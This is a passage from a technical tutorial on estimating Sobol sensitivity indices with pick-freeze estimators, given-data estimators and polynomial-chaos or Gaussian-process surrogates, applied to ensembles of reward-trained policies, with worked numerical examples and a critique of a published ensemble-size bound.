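The first formula is the Saltelli estimator and the second is the Jansen estimator.

In the Saltelli estimator, row v of B and row v of AB_i have the same value of input i and independent values of all other inputs. Given X_i, the two outputs are independent and both have mean E[Y | X_i], so their product averages to E[E[Y | X_i]²]. Row v of A and row v of B are fully independent, so the product of their outputs averages to f₀². Subtracting the second average from the first gives Var(E[Y | X_i]), the numerator of S_i. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, write this numerator as the covariance of the two outputs that share X_i, which leads to a slightly different estimator.

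The Jansen estimator averages, over rows v, half the squared difference between the model's outputs on row v of A and row v of AB_i. The two rows share every input except i, so given the shared inputs, the outputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Half the expected squared difference between two such draws equals the distribution's variance, so the average estimates E[Var(Y | all inputs but i)], the numerator of T_i.

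The typical error of both estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, note that this requires only a finite fourth moment of the output. The function doesn't have to be smooth, which is useful for a policy whose behaviour can change abruptly.

### Sixteen runs of the example function

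For the function y = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ from the first section, four rows take 4 × (2 + 2) = 16 runs. Suppose the draws are these:

| Row | A | B | f(A) | f(B) | f(AB_1) | f(AB_2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −1) | (1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) | −2 | −1.75 | −0.75 | −2 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0) | (−1, 1) | 3 | −2 | −2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

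In the first row, AB_1 takes x₁ = 1 from B and x₂ = −1 from A, which gives y = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. That row adds 3 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.5 to the sum for S₁. The other rows add −2.19, 10 and 0.375, so the average is 2.42. The eight outputs for A and B have variance 3.78, so the estimate of S₁ is 2.42/3.78 = 0.64.

| Index | Exact value | Estimate from 4 rows | Standard error, N = 4 | Standard error, N = 1,000 |
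|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0.667 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.051 |
| S₂ | 0.167 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.029 |
| T₁ | 0.833 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.054 |
| T₂ | 0.333 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.027 |

(The standard errors follow from the moments of the normal distribution and treat the total variance as known.)

The four-row estimates are close to the exact values by luck, since their standard errors are larger than most of the indices. Even with N = 1,000 rows, which require 4,000 runs, a 95% interval for S₁ extends about 0.10 on either side of the estimate. Reducing the standard error of that estimate to 0.01 would take about 26,000 rows and 104,000 runs.

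With five inputs and N = 1,000, the procedure needs 7,000 runs. If the model is a fixed reward model and the inputs are features of the text, this requires scoring 7,000 texts, which is easy. If each run retrains the reward model and takes an hour, the runs would occupy one machine for 292 days. The same formulas apply in both cases. When the inputs are the data sample and the seed, one hybrid run trains on B's data with A's seed and the other on A's data with B's seed. Together with the A and B runs, they make each row a small crossed experiment with two data samples and two seeds.

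### Measuring and reducing the sampling error

The simplest improvement is to subtract the average output before using the Saltelli estimator. Adding 10 to every output of the example function changes none of its indices, but at N = 1,000 it raises the standard error of S₁ from 0.05 to 0.17. The error grows because the formula then multiplies each difference by a much larger number. Raw reward scores can easily have this problem, since their overall level is often arbitrary. The Jansen estimator uses only differences, so adding a constant doesn't affect it.

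Quasi-random sampling replaces independent draws, which form clusters and leave gaps by chance, with a sequence that fills the input space evenly by placing new points in the gaps. The most common sequence is also named after Sobol' and is most even when N is a power of two. The analyst generates one sequence with 2d columns, uses the first d for A and the rest for B, and converts each column to the distribution of its input. The method helps with numerical inputs such as a reward weight or response length. It doesn't help with seeds, because seeds with nearby values are no more alike than any other two.

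A bootstrap interval estimates the sampling error in the indices without new model runs. The analyst draws N row numbers with replacement, keeps the outputs from A, B and all the hybrids together for each row, and recomputes the indices. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each index form an approximate 95% interval. This method assumes independent rows. Quasi-random points are not independent, so it is better to repeat the whole calculation with several differently randomised sequences and compare the indices.

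A convergence plot shows the estimates and their intervals as N increases, for example at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rows. A flat line alone is weak evidence of convergence, since the estimate at 2,000 rows reuses the first 1,000. The intervals should also be narrow enough for the decision at hand. Francom and Nachtsheim found that a pick-freeze estimator with nearly 1,000 runs, or only about 83 rows, still had large uncertainty on their ten-parameter model of material stress.

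Another check is to add a dummy input that the model ignores, so its true index is zero. With the Saltelli and Jansen formulas, the dummy's estimate is exactly zero whenever runs are repeatable, because swapping its column doesn't change the output, so it can't be used to measure the sampling error of the other indices. A nonzero estimate is a sign of noise in the runs, such as from sampled answers or training that isn't reproducible. If this noise makes up 10% of the output variance, the dummy's total-order index will be about 0.10, and that of every real input will be too high by the same amount.

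The dummy input is more informative with the covariance form, where its estimated index is the covariance between the outputs for A and B divided by the variance. The true covariance is zero, so any nonzero estimate is sampling error. Calculating the estimate takes no extra runs.

### Negative estimates

A Sobol index is a ratio of variances, so it can't be negative, but its Saltelli estimate can be, because the estimator averages products that can have either sign. In the sixteen-run example, the four rows add 6.75, 0, −5 and −0.375 to the sum for S₂. Without the first row, the estimate would be −0.52. A negative estimate means that the true index is small compared with the sampling error, not that the input reduces the variance.

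Even large samples can produce negative estimates. In *Learning to Choose* (Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues, 2026), language model agents select and run sensitivity methods. One test uses a standard function with 15 inputs of steadily decreasing importance. With N = 25,000, the first-order and total-order estimates for the eight least important inputs were negative in all three sessions. The agent that reviewed the results attributed this to estimation noise and recommended a larger N.

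That diagnosis fits the exact values. The function's formula gives first-order indices from about 0.00004 to 0.005 for these eight inputs. For an input that hardly matters, the covariance form has a standard error of about 1/√N, or 0.006 here, which is larger than any of these indices. The errors also tend to have the same sign, because swapping an unimportant input barely changes the output. Every hybrid output is therefore nearly equal to f(A), and all eight estimates contain the same accidental correlation between f(A) and f(B). Doubling N would reduce the noise by only 29%. For most purposes, reporting that these indices are below about 0.01 is enough.

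The negative total-order estimates also show that the software wasn't using the Jansen estimator, which averages squares and therefore can't go below zero. With that estimator, sampling error never shows up as a negative value, so a small positive T_i still needs a confidence interval.

Costa and colleagues avoid negative values with an algorithm that estimates the shares of all inputs and interactions together, forcing them to be non-negative and to sum to 1. In their tests, when the algorithm ran long enough, its estimates varied less than ordinary pick-freeze estimates. But the constraint makes the results look plausible even when the sample is far too small.

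### Which total-order estimator to use

Most comparisons of estimators use a few test functions, and which estimator performs best can depend on the functions chosen. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, instead built a random function for each of 18,432 simulations. Each function had 3 to 100 inputs and was built by combining ten basic shapes, including straight lines, steps and waves, with some two-way and three-way interactions. They also varied the input distributions, the number of runs (from 10 to about 1,000) and whether sampling was random or quasi-random.

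Four of the eight estimators ranked the inputs well, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between the estimated and true rankings: Jansen, Janon/Monod, Azzini and Rosati, and Razavi and Gupta. The other four had medians between about 0.2 and 0.35. Razavi and Gupta's estimator ranked inputs well but overestimated the indices themselves, so Puy and colleagues recommend only the first three when the values matter. (One of the weak estimators also bears Saltelli's name, but it is an older total-order formula and not the first-order estimator above.)

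The weak estimators failed partly because they can give impossible values. For example, Homma and Saltelli's formula subtracts an average product of outputs from the total variance. When the true index is small, these two numbers are large and nearly equal, so a small error in either can make the result negative. In the simulations where this estimator reversed the true ranking, typically 25% to 75% of its indices were negative.

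Quasi-random sampling brought seven of the eight estimators closer to the true values. Strongly skewed input distributions made the four best estimators less accurate. The "true" indices were estimates from the Jansen formula with 2,048 rows. This might slightly favour the Jansen estimator, but the gap between the two groups is too large for this to explain.

The best estimators needed few runs to rank inputs. With 2 to 20 runs per input, the median correlation was about 0.9 for Jansen and Janon/Monod, and it was nearly perfect with 40 to 60. However, in the random functions, about 20% of the inputs produce about 80% of the effects, so five sources of similar importance would be harder to rank.

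### Estimates from runs that already exist

Pick-freeze needs runs at settings the analyst chooses. A developer who already has an ensemble, and has recorded each input's value for every member, can instead use given-data estimators. These use runs in which an input has nearly the same value by chance.

The simplest method is binning, described in *Simple binning algorithm and SimDec visualization for comprehensive sensitivity analysis* (2023). The method divides the range of X_i into bins, averages the output in each bin, and divides the variance of these averages by the total variance. The same runs can be used for every input. Fewer bins give less noisy estimates.

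In a small sample, though, the averages vary even when the input has no effect. With 50 runs in ten equal bins, each average covers only five runs, and an irrelevant input gets an index of about 0.18 on average. With five bins the figure is about 0.08. This is the same error as counting leftover seed variation as an effect of the data. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, use a formula that largely avoids it:

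S_i ≈ 1 − Σ (n_k/N) · s_k² / s²

Here n_k is the number of runs in bin k, s_k² is the sample variance of the output within that bin, and s² is the sample variance over all N runs. For an irrelevant input, the variance within the bins is about equal to the total variance, so the estimate is close to zero and can be positive or negative.

Bins that are too wide cause the opposite error, an underestimate, because any effect of X_i within a bin counts as unexplained variance. Portone and colleagues tested a function containing the square of a normally distributed input. With 50 bins holding equal numbers of runs, the estimate for that input was clearly too low even with 100,000 runs, because the outermost bins were wide and the square changes fastest there. Bins of equal width gave a much smaller error.

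Portone and colleagues designed their method for neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs, most of them unimportant. To measure the noise, they mirror the negative estimates around zero and compute the standard deviation of the result. They treat any index below four standard deviations as indistinguishable from zero. An analyst with only five inputs would have too few negative estimates for this, but can instead shuffle the recorded values of one input among the runs, recompute its index, and repeat this 1,000 times. Each shuffled column is a dummy input, so the 95th percentile of the 1,000 estimates is a reasonable noise floor.

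*Rank-based estimators* need no bins. Gamboa and colleagues adapted a correlation coefficient by Sourav Chatterjee. They sort the runs by X_i and pair each output Y_j with the output of the next run in the order, Y_next(j), pairing the last run with the first. The estimate is

S_i ≈ [(1/n) Σ Y_j · Y_next(j) − Ȳ²] / [(1/n) Σ Y_j² − Ȳ²]

where Ȳ is the mean output. Neighbours in this order have nearly the same X_i and independent values of the other inputs, so they behave almost like a pick-freeze pair. Sorting the same n runs by each input in turn gives all the first-order indices.

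Gamboa and colleagues compared this with the covariance form of pick-freeze on a function of six inputs, repeating each estimate 500 times in the main comparison. The table gives the square roots of their mean squared errors, so that the errors are on the same scale as the indices.

| Total runs | Typical error, pick-freeze | Typical error, rank-based |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.34–0.41 | 0.11–0.13 |
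| 350 | 0.13–0.16 | 0.05–0.06 |
| 700 | 0.10 | 0.03–0.04 |

(The ranges cover the six inputs.)

The rank-based estimator was about three times as accurate for the same number of runs. Even so, its error with 70 runs was larger than the exact indices of the three least important inputs (0.07, 0.05 and 0.04).

Given-data methods rely on the output changing gradually with the input. Costa and colleagues tested two kernel estimators, which average over nearby runs, on a function with a jump. Both gave incorrect indices, while pick-freeze still worked. The inputs in that test were also unbounded, which breaks another assumption of the kernel method, so the jump may not be the only cause of the errors.

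The ordinary bootstrap can also fail. *On the failure of the bootstrap for Chatterjee's rank correlation* (Lin and Han, 2023) proves that it gives the wrong variance for Chatterjee's coefficient when the two variables are independent. The Sobol version has a similar problem because drawing n runs with replacement produces duplicates, which end up next to each other after sorting. About 37% of the pairs then consist of a run and its copy, so an irrelevant input gets an average index of about 0.37 in the resampled data. *A Simple Bootstrap for Chatterjee's Rank Correlation* (Dette and Kroll, 2023) proves that drawing fewer than n runs each time can give valid results for the original coefficient. Duplicates are rare if the number drawn is much smaller than n, but this leaves very few runs when n is 50.

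### What 10 to 50 trained models can support

Ten models can give a rough estimate of the total disagreement. If the outputs are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation is 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate with ten models, and 0.84 to 1.25 times the estimate with 50.

Dividing that disagreement among sources is much harder. For an irrelevant input, the rank-based estimate has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten models and 0.14 for 50. With ten models, even an index of 0.5 could be noise. With 50 models, one irrelevant input in twenty will get an index above about 0.23, and if there are five irrelevant inputs, the chance that at least one does is roughly 23%. An estimate of 0.6 from 50 models is therefore good evidence that an input matters, but a difference between 0.2 and 0.1 is not meaningful.

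According to Portone and colleagues, given-data methods need far more samples to estimate total-order indices than first-order indices. Subtracting the sum of the first-order estimates from 1 gives the share of the variance due to all interactions combined, but the result accumulates the errors in those estimates. With five inputs and 50 models, the standard error of this share would be about 0.3 if the individual errors were independent.

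A developer who hasn't trained the models yet could use pick-freeze to estimate only the total-order indices, which takes N(d + 1) runs because it doesn't need the outputs for B. With five sources, 48 training runs are enough for eight rows. On the example function, eight rows would leave T₁ with a standard error of 0.60. The benchmark by Puy and colleagues suggests that such a small design can still identify one or two dominant sources, but the estimated values would be too imprecise to use.

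Given-data methods also can't handle the seed or the data sample directly, because sorting by seed number puts unrelated runs next to each other. Both need a crossed or nested design. For numerical inputs, such as reward weights or principal components of the reward, a surrogate fitted to the ensemble can often give better estimates from the same 50 runs.

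## Estimating indices through a fitted surrogate

A surrogate is a quick-to-evaluate function that a developer fits to a few compute-intensive training runs and then uses in their place. Each ensemble member supplies one data point, consisting of its inputs, such as its positions along the principal components of the reward, and its output. Evaluating the fitted function takes a tiny fraction of a second, so pick-freeze with millions of rows becomes practical. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) separates the sampling error in the estimated indices from metamodel error, which is caused by differences between the surrogate and the process it replaces. Evaluating the surrogate more times reduces only the sampling error.

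Polynomial chaos has no sampling error of this type, because the Sobol indices of the surrogate follow directly from its coefficients.

### Polynomials matched to the inputs

A polynomial chaos expansion (PCE) writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials in the inputs:

y ≈ Σ c_α Ψ_α(x)

The polynomials are orthonormal under the inputs' distribution. This means that each one except the constant has mean 0 and variance 1, and that no two are correlated. For a standard normal input, the Hermite polynomials have this property after scaling. The first four are

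1, x, (x² − 1)/√2, (x³ − 3x)/√6

The third comes from x², which has mean 1 and variance 2, so subtracting 1 and dividing by √2 gives mean 0 and variance 1. For an input spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the scaled Legendre polynomials do the same job:

1, √3·x, √5(3x² − 1)/2, √7(5x³ − 3x)/2

In *Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion*, Exenberger, Ranftl and Peharz (2025) credit Norbert Wiener (1938) with the Hermite version and Xiu and Karniadakis (2002) with the extension to other distributions.

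With several inputs, each Ψ_α is a product of one polynomial per input, and α lists their degrees. For two normal inputs, α = (1, 1) gives x₁x₂ and α = (0, 2) gives (x₂² − 1)/√2. If the inputs are independent, the products are orthonormal too. The full expansion is infinite, so the analyst keeps only the products of total degree at most p.

### Indices from squared coefficients

The terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the variance of the surrogate is the sum of its squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. Each term also averages to zero over any input it contains. Collecting the terms that contain exactly the same inputs therefore gives the Hoeffding decomposition. All the terms in x_i alone make up its main effect, and all the terms that contain both x_i and x_j, and nothing else, make up their interaction. Hence

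S_i = (sum of c_α² over terms containing only x_i) / (sum of c_α² over all terms except the constant)

T_i = (sum of c_α² over terms containing x_i) / (the same denominator)

*A tree-based Polynomial Chaos expansion for surrogate modeling and sensitivity analysis* (2025) credits this result to a 2008 paper by Bruno Sudret.

The example function y = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ is already a Hermite expansion, with coefficients 2, 1 and 1. Their squares are 4, 1 and 1, so S₁ = 4/6, S₂ = 1/6, T₁ = 5/6 and T₂ = 2/6, as before.

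The squared coefficients of an ordinary polynomial don't always give its Sobol indices. Portone and colleagues use x₁ + x₂² + x₁x₂ with standard normal inputs as a test function. All three coefficients are 1, but x₂² equals 1 + √2 · (x₂² − 1)/√2, so its coefficient in the normalized Hermite basis is √2. The squared Hermite coefficients of the three terms are 1, 2 and 1, which gives S₁ = 0.25, S₂ = 0.50, T₁ = 0.50 and T₂ = 0.75.

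A surrogate can save many runs when its form matches the function. A polynomial of degree 2 in two inputs has six coefficients. The eight outputs f(A) and f(B) in the pick-freeze example are enough to recover all six exactly, and the exact indices can be computed from them. Pick-freeze, by contrast, needed about 104,000 runs to reduce the standard error of S₁ to 0.01. The comparison favors the surrogate because the function is a polynomial of low degree and the runs contain no noise.

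### Fitting the coefficients

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between the surrogate and the observed outputs. Ridge regression, which Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues use, adds a penalty:

minimise Σ (surrogate − output)² + λ Σ c_α²

The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero and keeps the solution unique when there are fewer runs than coefficients. With many runs it shrinks all coefficients by nearly the same factor, so the indices hardly change. With few runs it shrinks the poorly determined coefficients most, and the indices then depend partly on λ. (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues describe λ in two ways: their main text chooses it separately for each action by cross-validation, and their supplement fixes it at 0.0001 in all experiments.)

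The number of coefficients for d inputs and degree p is

C(d + p, p) = (d + p)! / (d! p!)

Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, recommend two to three runs for each coefficient as a rule of thumb.

| Inputs | Degree | Coefficients | Runs under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 21 | 42–63 |
| 5 | 2 | 21 | 42–63 |
| 5 | 3 | 56 | 112–168 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 504–756 |
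| 10 | 3 | 286 | 572–858 |

Most of the GFlowNet ensembles that Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues used for fitting had 30 to 100 members. A fit with 21 coefficients satisfies the rule with 50 members but not with 30. For their chemical reaction task, they fit 56 coefficients to 50 members, so without the penalty infinitely many cubic polynomials would pass through every data point, even if the outputs were random numbers. One of their smaller tests fits 21 coefficients to 15 members.

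An ensemble of 50 can therefore support about five inputs at degree 2 or two inputs at degree 5. Ten inputs at degree 3 require a larger ensemble unless most of the coefficients are zero.

### A bound on the ensemble size

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues give a formula, Theorem A, for how many members are enough. Let P be the number of coefficients, K the number of actions other than the reference, and σ² the variance of the noise in the log-ratios. Let D_min be the smallest variance of the noise-free output for any action and step. The theorem states that if

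L ≥ P + 4Pσ² log(K·d/δ) / (D_min ε²)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated first-order index is within ε of its true value. The logarithm makes high confidence cheap, because a smaller δ raises the requirement only slightly.

The printed proof doesn't support the logarithm. It has three steps:

1. The expected squared error of the coefficients is at most about Pσ²/(L − P).
2. Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability. The chance that one particular index is off by more than ε is at most 4Pσ² / [(L − P) D_min ε²].
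3. The union bound adds up these chances over K actions, d inputs and m steps, and the sum must not exceed δ.

Solving the last condition for L gives

L ≥ P + 4Pσ² · K·d·m / (δ D_min ε²)

The noise term that the proof requires grows in proportion to 1/δ and to the number of indices. It also depends on the number of steps, m, which the theorem omits. For the reaction task, which has four steps, the paper's values of K = 3, d = 5 and δ = 0.05 give log(K·d/δ) = 5.7 and K·d·m/δ = 1,200. The proof therefore requires a noise term 210 times as large as the theorem's. Even K = 3 is too small, because it suits the choice among four catalysts but not the choice among 24 additives.

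A logarithm normally comes from an exponentially decaying bound on the probability of large errors. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, so such a bound may be provable, but it would also have to control the randomness of the inputs. The proof also leaves out truncation error. If the true function isn't a polynomial of degree p, the estimates converge to the indices of its best polynomial approximation, and adding members doesn't remove the resulting error.

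The ensemble sizes that Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues derive from the theorem also seem doubtful. For the reaction task they report a minimum of 57 members, only one more than the number of coefficients. With an ensemble of that size, the noise term stays within their tolerance of ε = 0.05 only if σ² is less than about two millionths of D_min. Noise this low is hard to believe, because a new seed also changes the policy and the retained components leave out most of the variance in the rewards. Their minimum of 10 for the protein network equals the number of coefficients at degree 3, but the methods section gives degree 5 for that task, which would mean 21 coefficients.

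For a molecular design task with 20 fragments and five steps, the paper reports a minimum of 3,212 members. If δ is again 0.05, the proof gives a minimum of about 1.8 million. The paper describes its figure as conservative, which is reasonable because a bound of this type is sufficient but not necessary.

A rough standard error is more useful for planning. If L is much larger than P and the surrogate has the right form, noise gives each coefficient an error variance of about σ²/L, and the standard error of S_i is then about

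2 √[S_i (1 − S_i) σ² / (L·D)]

where D is the variance of the noise-free output. On the example function, with noise equal to 10% of D, 50 runs give S₁ a standard error of about 0.04. Pick-freeze needed 4,000 noise-free runs to reach 0.05.

### Seed noise looks like interaction

The formula above leaves out a bias. Two members with the same reward function but different seeds have different outputs, and some of this difference ends up in the fitted coefficients. The indices use squared coefficients, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. With ordinary least squares, noise of variance σ² adds at least σ²/L on average to every squared coefficient, and considerably more when L is close to P.

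Most coefficients describe interactions, so most of the false variance is attributed to interactions. Suppose a surrogate has five inputs and degree 3, and the output is pure seed noise. Of the 55 coefficients other than the constant, 15 describe main effects and 40 describe interactions. If the noise spreads evenly over all 55, each input has a first-order index of about 0.05 and a total-order index of about 0.38, and an analyst might report that the policy depends on complicated combinations of reward components. With two inputs and degree 5, the same noise gives first-order indices of about 0.25 and total-order indices of about 0.75.

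Noise distorts real effects too. Suppose we add seed noise with variance 6 to the example function, whose own variance is also 6, and fit a degree-5 polynomial to 50 members. Each of the 20 squared coefficients then gains at least 6/50 = 0.12 on average. Even with this minimum gain, S₁ falls from 0.67 to about 0.55, and the interaction's share rises from 0.17 to about 0.26.

The remedy is similar to the correction for leftover seed variation in a nested design. The analyst estimates σ² by retraining some members with new seeds and the same reward, then subtracts the expected noise contribution from each squared coefficient. For least squares, that contribution is σ² times the matching diagonal entry of (AᵀA)⁻¹, where A contains the polynomials' values at the L runs. A lower polynomial degree also helps because it leaves fewer coefficients to absorb noise.

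Noise also slows convergence. In *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, Panin (2019) derives rates at which the squared error of the indices falls with more runs. Suppose a function of two inputs has smoothness 4 (roughly, four well-behaved derivatives) and is fitted by least squares with Chebyshev or trigonometric functions. Doubling the number of runs then divides the error bound by 16 if the output has no noise, but by only 1.7 if it does, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Much of the evidence for surrogates comes from deterministic engineering simulations, so developers shouldn't expect the same accuracy from the same number of noisy training runs.

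### Gaussian processes and uncertainty about the indices

A Gaussian process makes no commitment to a polynomial. It begins with a probability distribution over functions, in which outputs at similar inputs are strongly correlated, and updates that distribution on the observed runs. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, give the standard formulas for the output at a new input. If the process has mean zero before any runs,

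mean = kᵀK⁻¹y, variance = v − kᵀK⁻¹k

where y holds the observed outputs, K their covariances with one another, k their covariances with the output at the new input, and v the variance there before any runs.

Suppose every output starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the surrogate is fitted to a single run with output 2. If the correlation between that output and the output at a new input is 0.8, the prediction at the new input is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. At an input far from the run, the correlation is near zero, so the prediction has mean close to 0 and variance close to 1.

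Collins and colleagues recommend adding a variance term, called a nugget, to the diagonal of K when the simulator itself is random, so a nugget suits seed noise. In the example, a nugget of 0.25 lowers the prediction to 0.8 × 2/1.25 = 1.28 and raises the variance of the underlying function to 0.49, because one noisy run is weaker evidence. The nugget also estimates the average variance between seeds, which is the numerator of the seed's total-order index. But if every member has a different reward and only one seed, this estimate relies on the assumption that the underlying function is smooth.

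The updated distribution also describes uncertainty about the indices. Le Gratiet and colleagues explain the procedure:

1. Draw a complete function from the distribution, evaluated at all the points that pick-freeze needs.
2. Compute the Sobol indices of that function.
3. Repeat with many functions. The average is the estimate, and the spread shows how uncertain the index is because the runs don't determine the function.

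The pick-freeze sample should have enough rows to make sampling error negligible. Analysts often take a shortcut and compute the indices once, from the surrogate's mean prediction. Le Gratiet and colleagues warn that this can bias the indices and gives no measure of their error.

These intervals depend on the assumed correlations. Each input has a length scale, which sets how quickly the output changes as that input varies, and 50 runs in five dimensions may be too few to estimate the length scales well. Most software picks one best value for each. Collins and colleagues describe averaging over all plausible values instead, which can give better-calibrated intervals when runs are few. Exact Gaussian processes become slow with many runs, but not with 50 or even 500.

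Le Gratiet and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with polynomial chaos on deterministic test functions. On a wavy function of three inputs, polynomial chaos reached good accuracy with about 60 runs and the Gaussian process with about 100. On a function of 15 inputs whose largest index is 0.604, both had a typical error of about 0.035 with 100 runs. With 500 runs, the error fell to 0.007 for polynomial chaos and 0.012 for the Gaussian process. On a harder function of 20 inputs, polynomial chaos was much less reliable than the Gaussian process in small samples. Le Gratiet and colleagues think this is probably because they gave the Gaussian process more prior information about the function's shape.

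### Sparse, arbitrary and deep expansions

A full expansion of degree 3 in 15 inputs has 816 coefficients, yet the 15-input comparison needed only 100 runs. Le Gratiet and colleagues used *sparse polynomial chaos*, which searches a large set of candidate terms and keeps only those that improve the fit. The method relies on the observation that main effects and interactions among few inputs govern most physical systems. Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026) call this the sparsity-of-effects principle in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*. Whether retrained policies behave this way has to be tested.

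A zero from a sparse fit means that the algorithm didn't select the input, which is weak evidence that the input is irrelevant. On the 20-input function with 100 runs, the median first-order estimate was zero for five inputs whose true indices were between 0.005 and 0.017. For the most important input, the median estimate was 0.192, compared with a true value of 0.150.

*Arbitrary polynomial chaos* handles inputs that follow no standard distribution by constructing orthonormal polynomials from each input's observed values. If an analyst instead uses Hermite polynomials for an input that is actually uniform, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the term (x² − 1)/√2 has variance 0.4 instead of 1, so its squared coefficient overstates its contribution by a factor of 2.5. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues suggest arbitrary polynomial chaos for their non-normal principal components. The method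 corrects for the shape of each input's distribution but not for dependence between inputs. It also needs good estimates of high moments, up to the sixth for degree 3, and 50 members are too few to provide them.

*Deep polynomial chaos* replaces the single large sum with layers of sums and products. Each unit in the first layer is a small expansion in a few inputs, and the later layers combine units that share no inputs. When the inputs are independent, these sums and products can be averaged exactly, so the network still yields exact indices for the function it represents. On a test function with 100 inputs, Exenberger and colleagues obtained indices close to the true values. Indices estimated from an ordinary neural network were less accurate, even with 100 million evaluations.

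Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues mention deep expansions as a way to avoid the rapid growth in the number of coefficients. But Exenberger and colleagues used 10,000 runs for that test, which is feasible when the inputs are features of a fixed reward model but not when each run means retraining a policy. The result also depends on the network's random initial weights, and they trained several networks and discarded those that trained badly.

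*Structured Neural Chaos* (Corona Guevara and Hu, 2026) replaces the polynomials with small neural networks while keeping main effects and pairwise interactions separate. The expansion has no terms beyond pairs, so its indices can't measure an interaction among three inputs.

### Exact indices of the wrong function

The coefficient formula is exact, but only for the surrogate. With unlimited data, a straight-line surrogate (degree 1) fitted to the test function x₁ + x₂² + x₁x₂ assigns x₁ a coefficient of 1 and x₂ a coefficient of 0, because x₂² and x₁x₂ are uncorrelated with both inputs. The surrogate's exact indices are therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but in the true function x₂ has the larger first-order and total-order indices.

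Abrupt changes cause a milder version of this problem. If an output jumps from −1 to 1 when a normally distributed input crosses zero, the best polynomial captures 64% of its variance at degree 1, 74% at degree 3 and 79% at degree 5. A policy that switches actions at some reward value could behave similarly.

If truncation is the only error and the surrogate misses a fraction q of the variance, the true index lies between (1 − q)Ŝ and (1 − q)Ŝ + q, where Ŝ is the surrogate's index. With q = 0.05, the true index is between 0.57 and 0.62 for an estimate of 0.60, and between about 0.01 and 0.06 for an estimate of 0.01. With q = 0.50, the range for an estimate of 0.60 is 0.30 to 0.80. Errors in the coefficients widen these ranges.

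The limit is a reason to report the surrogate's error next to the indices, as Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) do in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*. They fitted 35 coefficients to 1,000 runs of a trained weld classifier with three varying inputs, and the surrogate's relative error was 0.057. If that error is a fraction of the variance, it is larger than their smallest index, which is 0.03 for one pairwise interaction.

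### Checking a surrogate

*Held-out error* is the most direct check. The developer keeps some ensemble members out of the fit, predicts their outputs, and computes

Q² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / (variance of the held-out outputs)

A Q² near 1 means the surrogate predicts new members well. Seed noise limits how high Q² can go, and retraining a few members with new seeds shows what that limit is. A Q² of 0.68 is close to the best possible if seeds account for 30% of the variance, but if they account for only 5%, the surrogate has missed variation it could have captured.

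*Leave-one-out error* uses every member for both fitting and testing. For least squares with a fixed set of terms, there is no need to refit. Le Gratiet and colleagues give the error for member i as

(output − surrogate) / (1 − h_i)

where the leverage h_i is the i-th diagonal entry of A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ and measures how strongly the fit at member i depends on that member's own output. The leverages average P/L. With 21 coefficients and 50 members, that is 0.42, and at this leverage the squared leave-one-out error is about three times the squared training error. As L approaches P, the training error goes to zero however bad the surrogate is. In a sparse expansion the selected terms depend on the data, so the analyst has to repeat the selection each time a member is left out.

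Hatstatt and colleagues use the jackknife+ method to build intervals around individual predictions from leave-one-out errors. A nominal 90% interval has guaranteed average coverage of at least 80%, and in practice coverage is usually close to 90%. The intervals are for the outputs, not the Sobol indices, but very wide intervals suggest that both the predictions and the index estimates may be unreliable.

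*Bootstrap refits* give an interval for each index. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues resample the training members with replacement 200 times, refit the expansion each time, and report the middle 90% of the indices. Because resampling creates duplicates, a resample of 30 members contains only about 19 distinct ones on average, fewer than the 21 coefficients of a two-input expansion of degree 5. A resample of 50 has about 32 distinct members, but the expansion in the reaction task has 56 coefficients. In both cases the penalty largely determines the result. Every refit also has the same polynomial form, so the interval can't reveal truncation error.

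Comparing the indices across polynomial degrees can reveal truncation error. In the straight-line example, going from degree 1 to degree 2 changes S₁ from 1 to 0.25. If the indices barely change between degrees 2 and 3 and the held-out error stays low, truncation is probably not a serious problem. If the interactions' share of the variance rises with the degree but Q² doesn't improve, the extra coefficients are probably fitting noise.

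Shuffling the outputs among the ensemble members and refitting the surrogate a few hundred times gives a noise floor for every S_i and T_i, as shuffling an input does for given-data estimators. A second test replaces the outputs with those of a known function, such as x₁ + x₂² + x₁x₂, at the ensemble's actual input values, and adds realistic seed noise. If the procedure can't recover the function's indices of 0.25 and 0.50 from those 50 points, its indices for the real policy aren't trustworthy.

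## A worked case: GFlowNet policies trained on uncertain rewards

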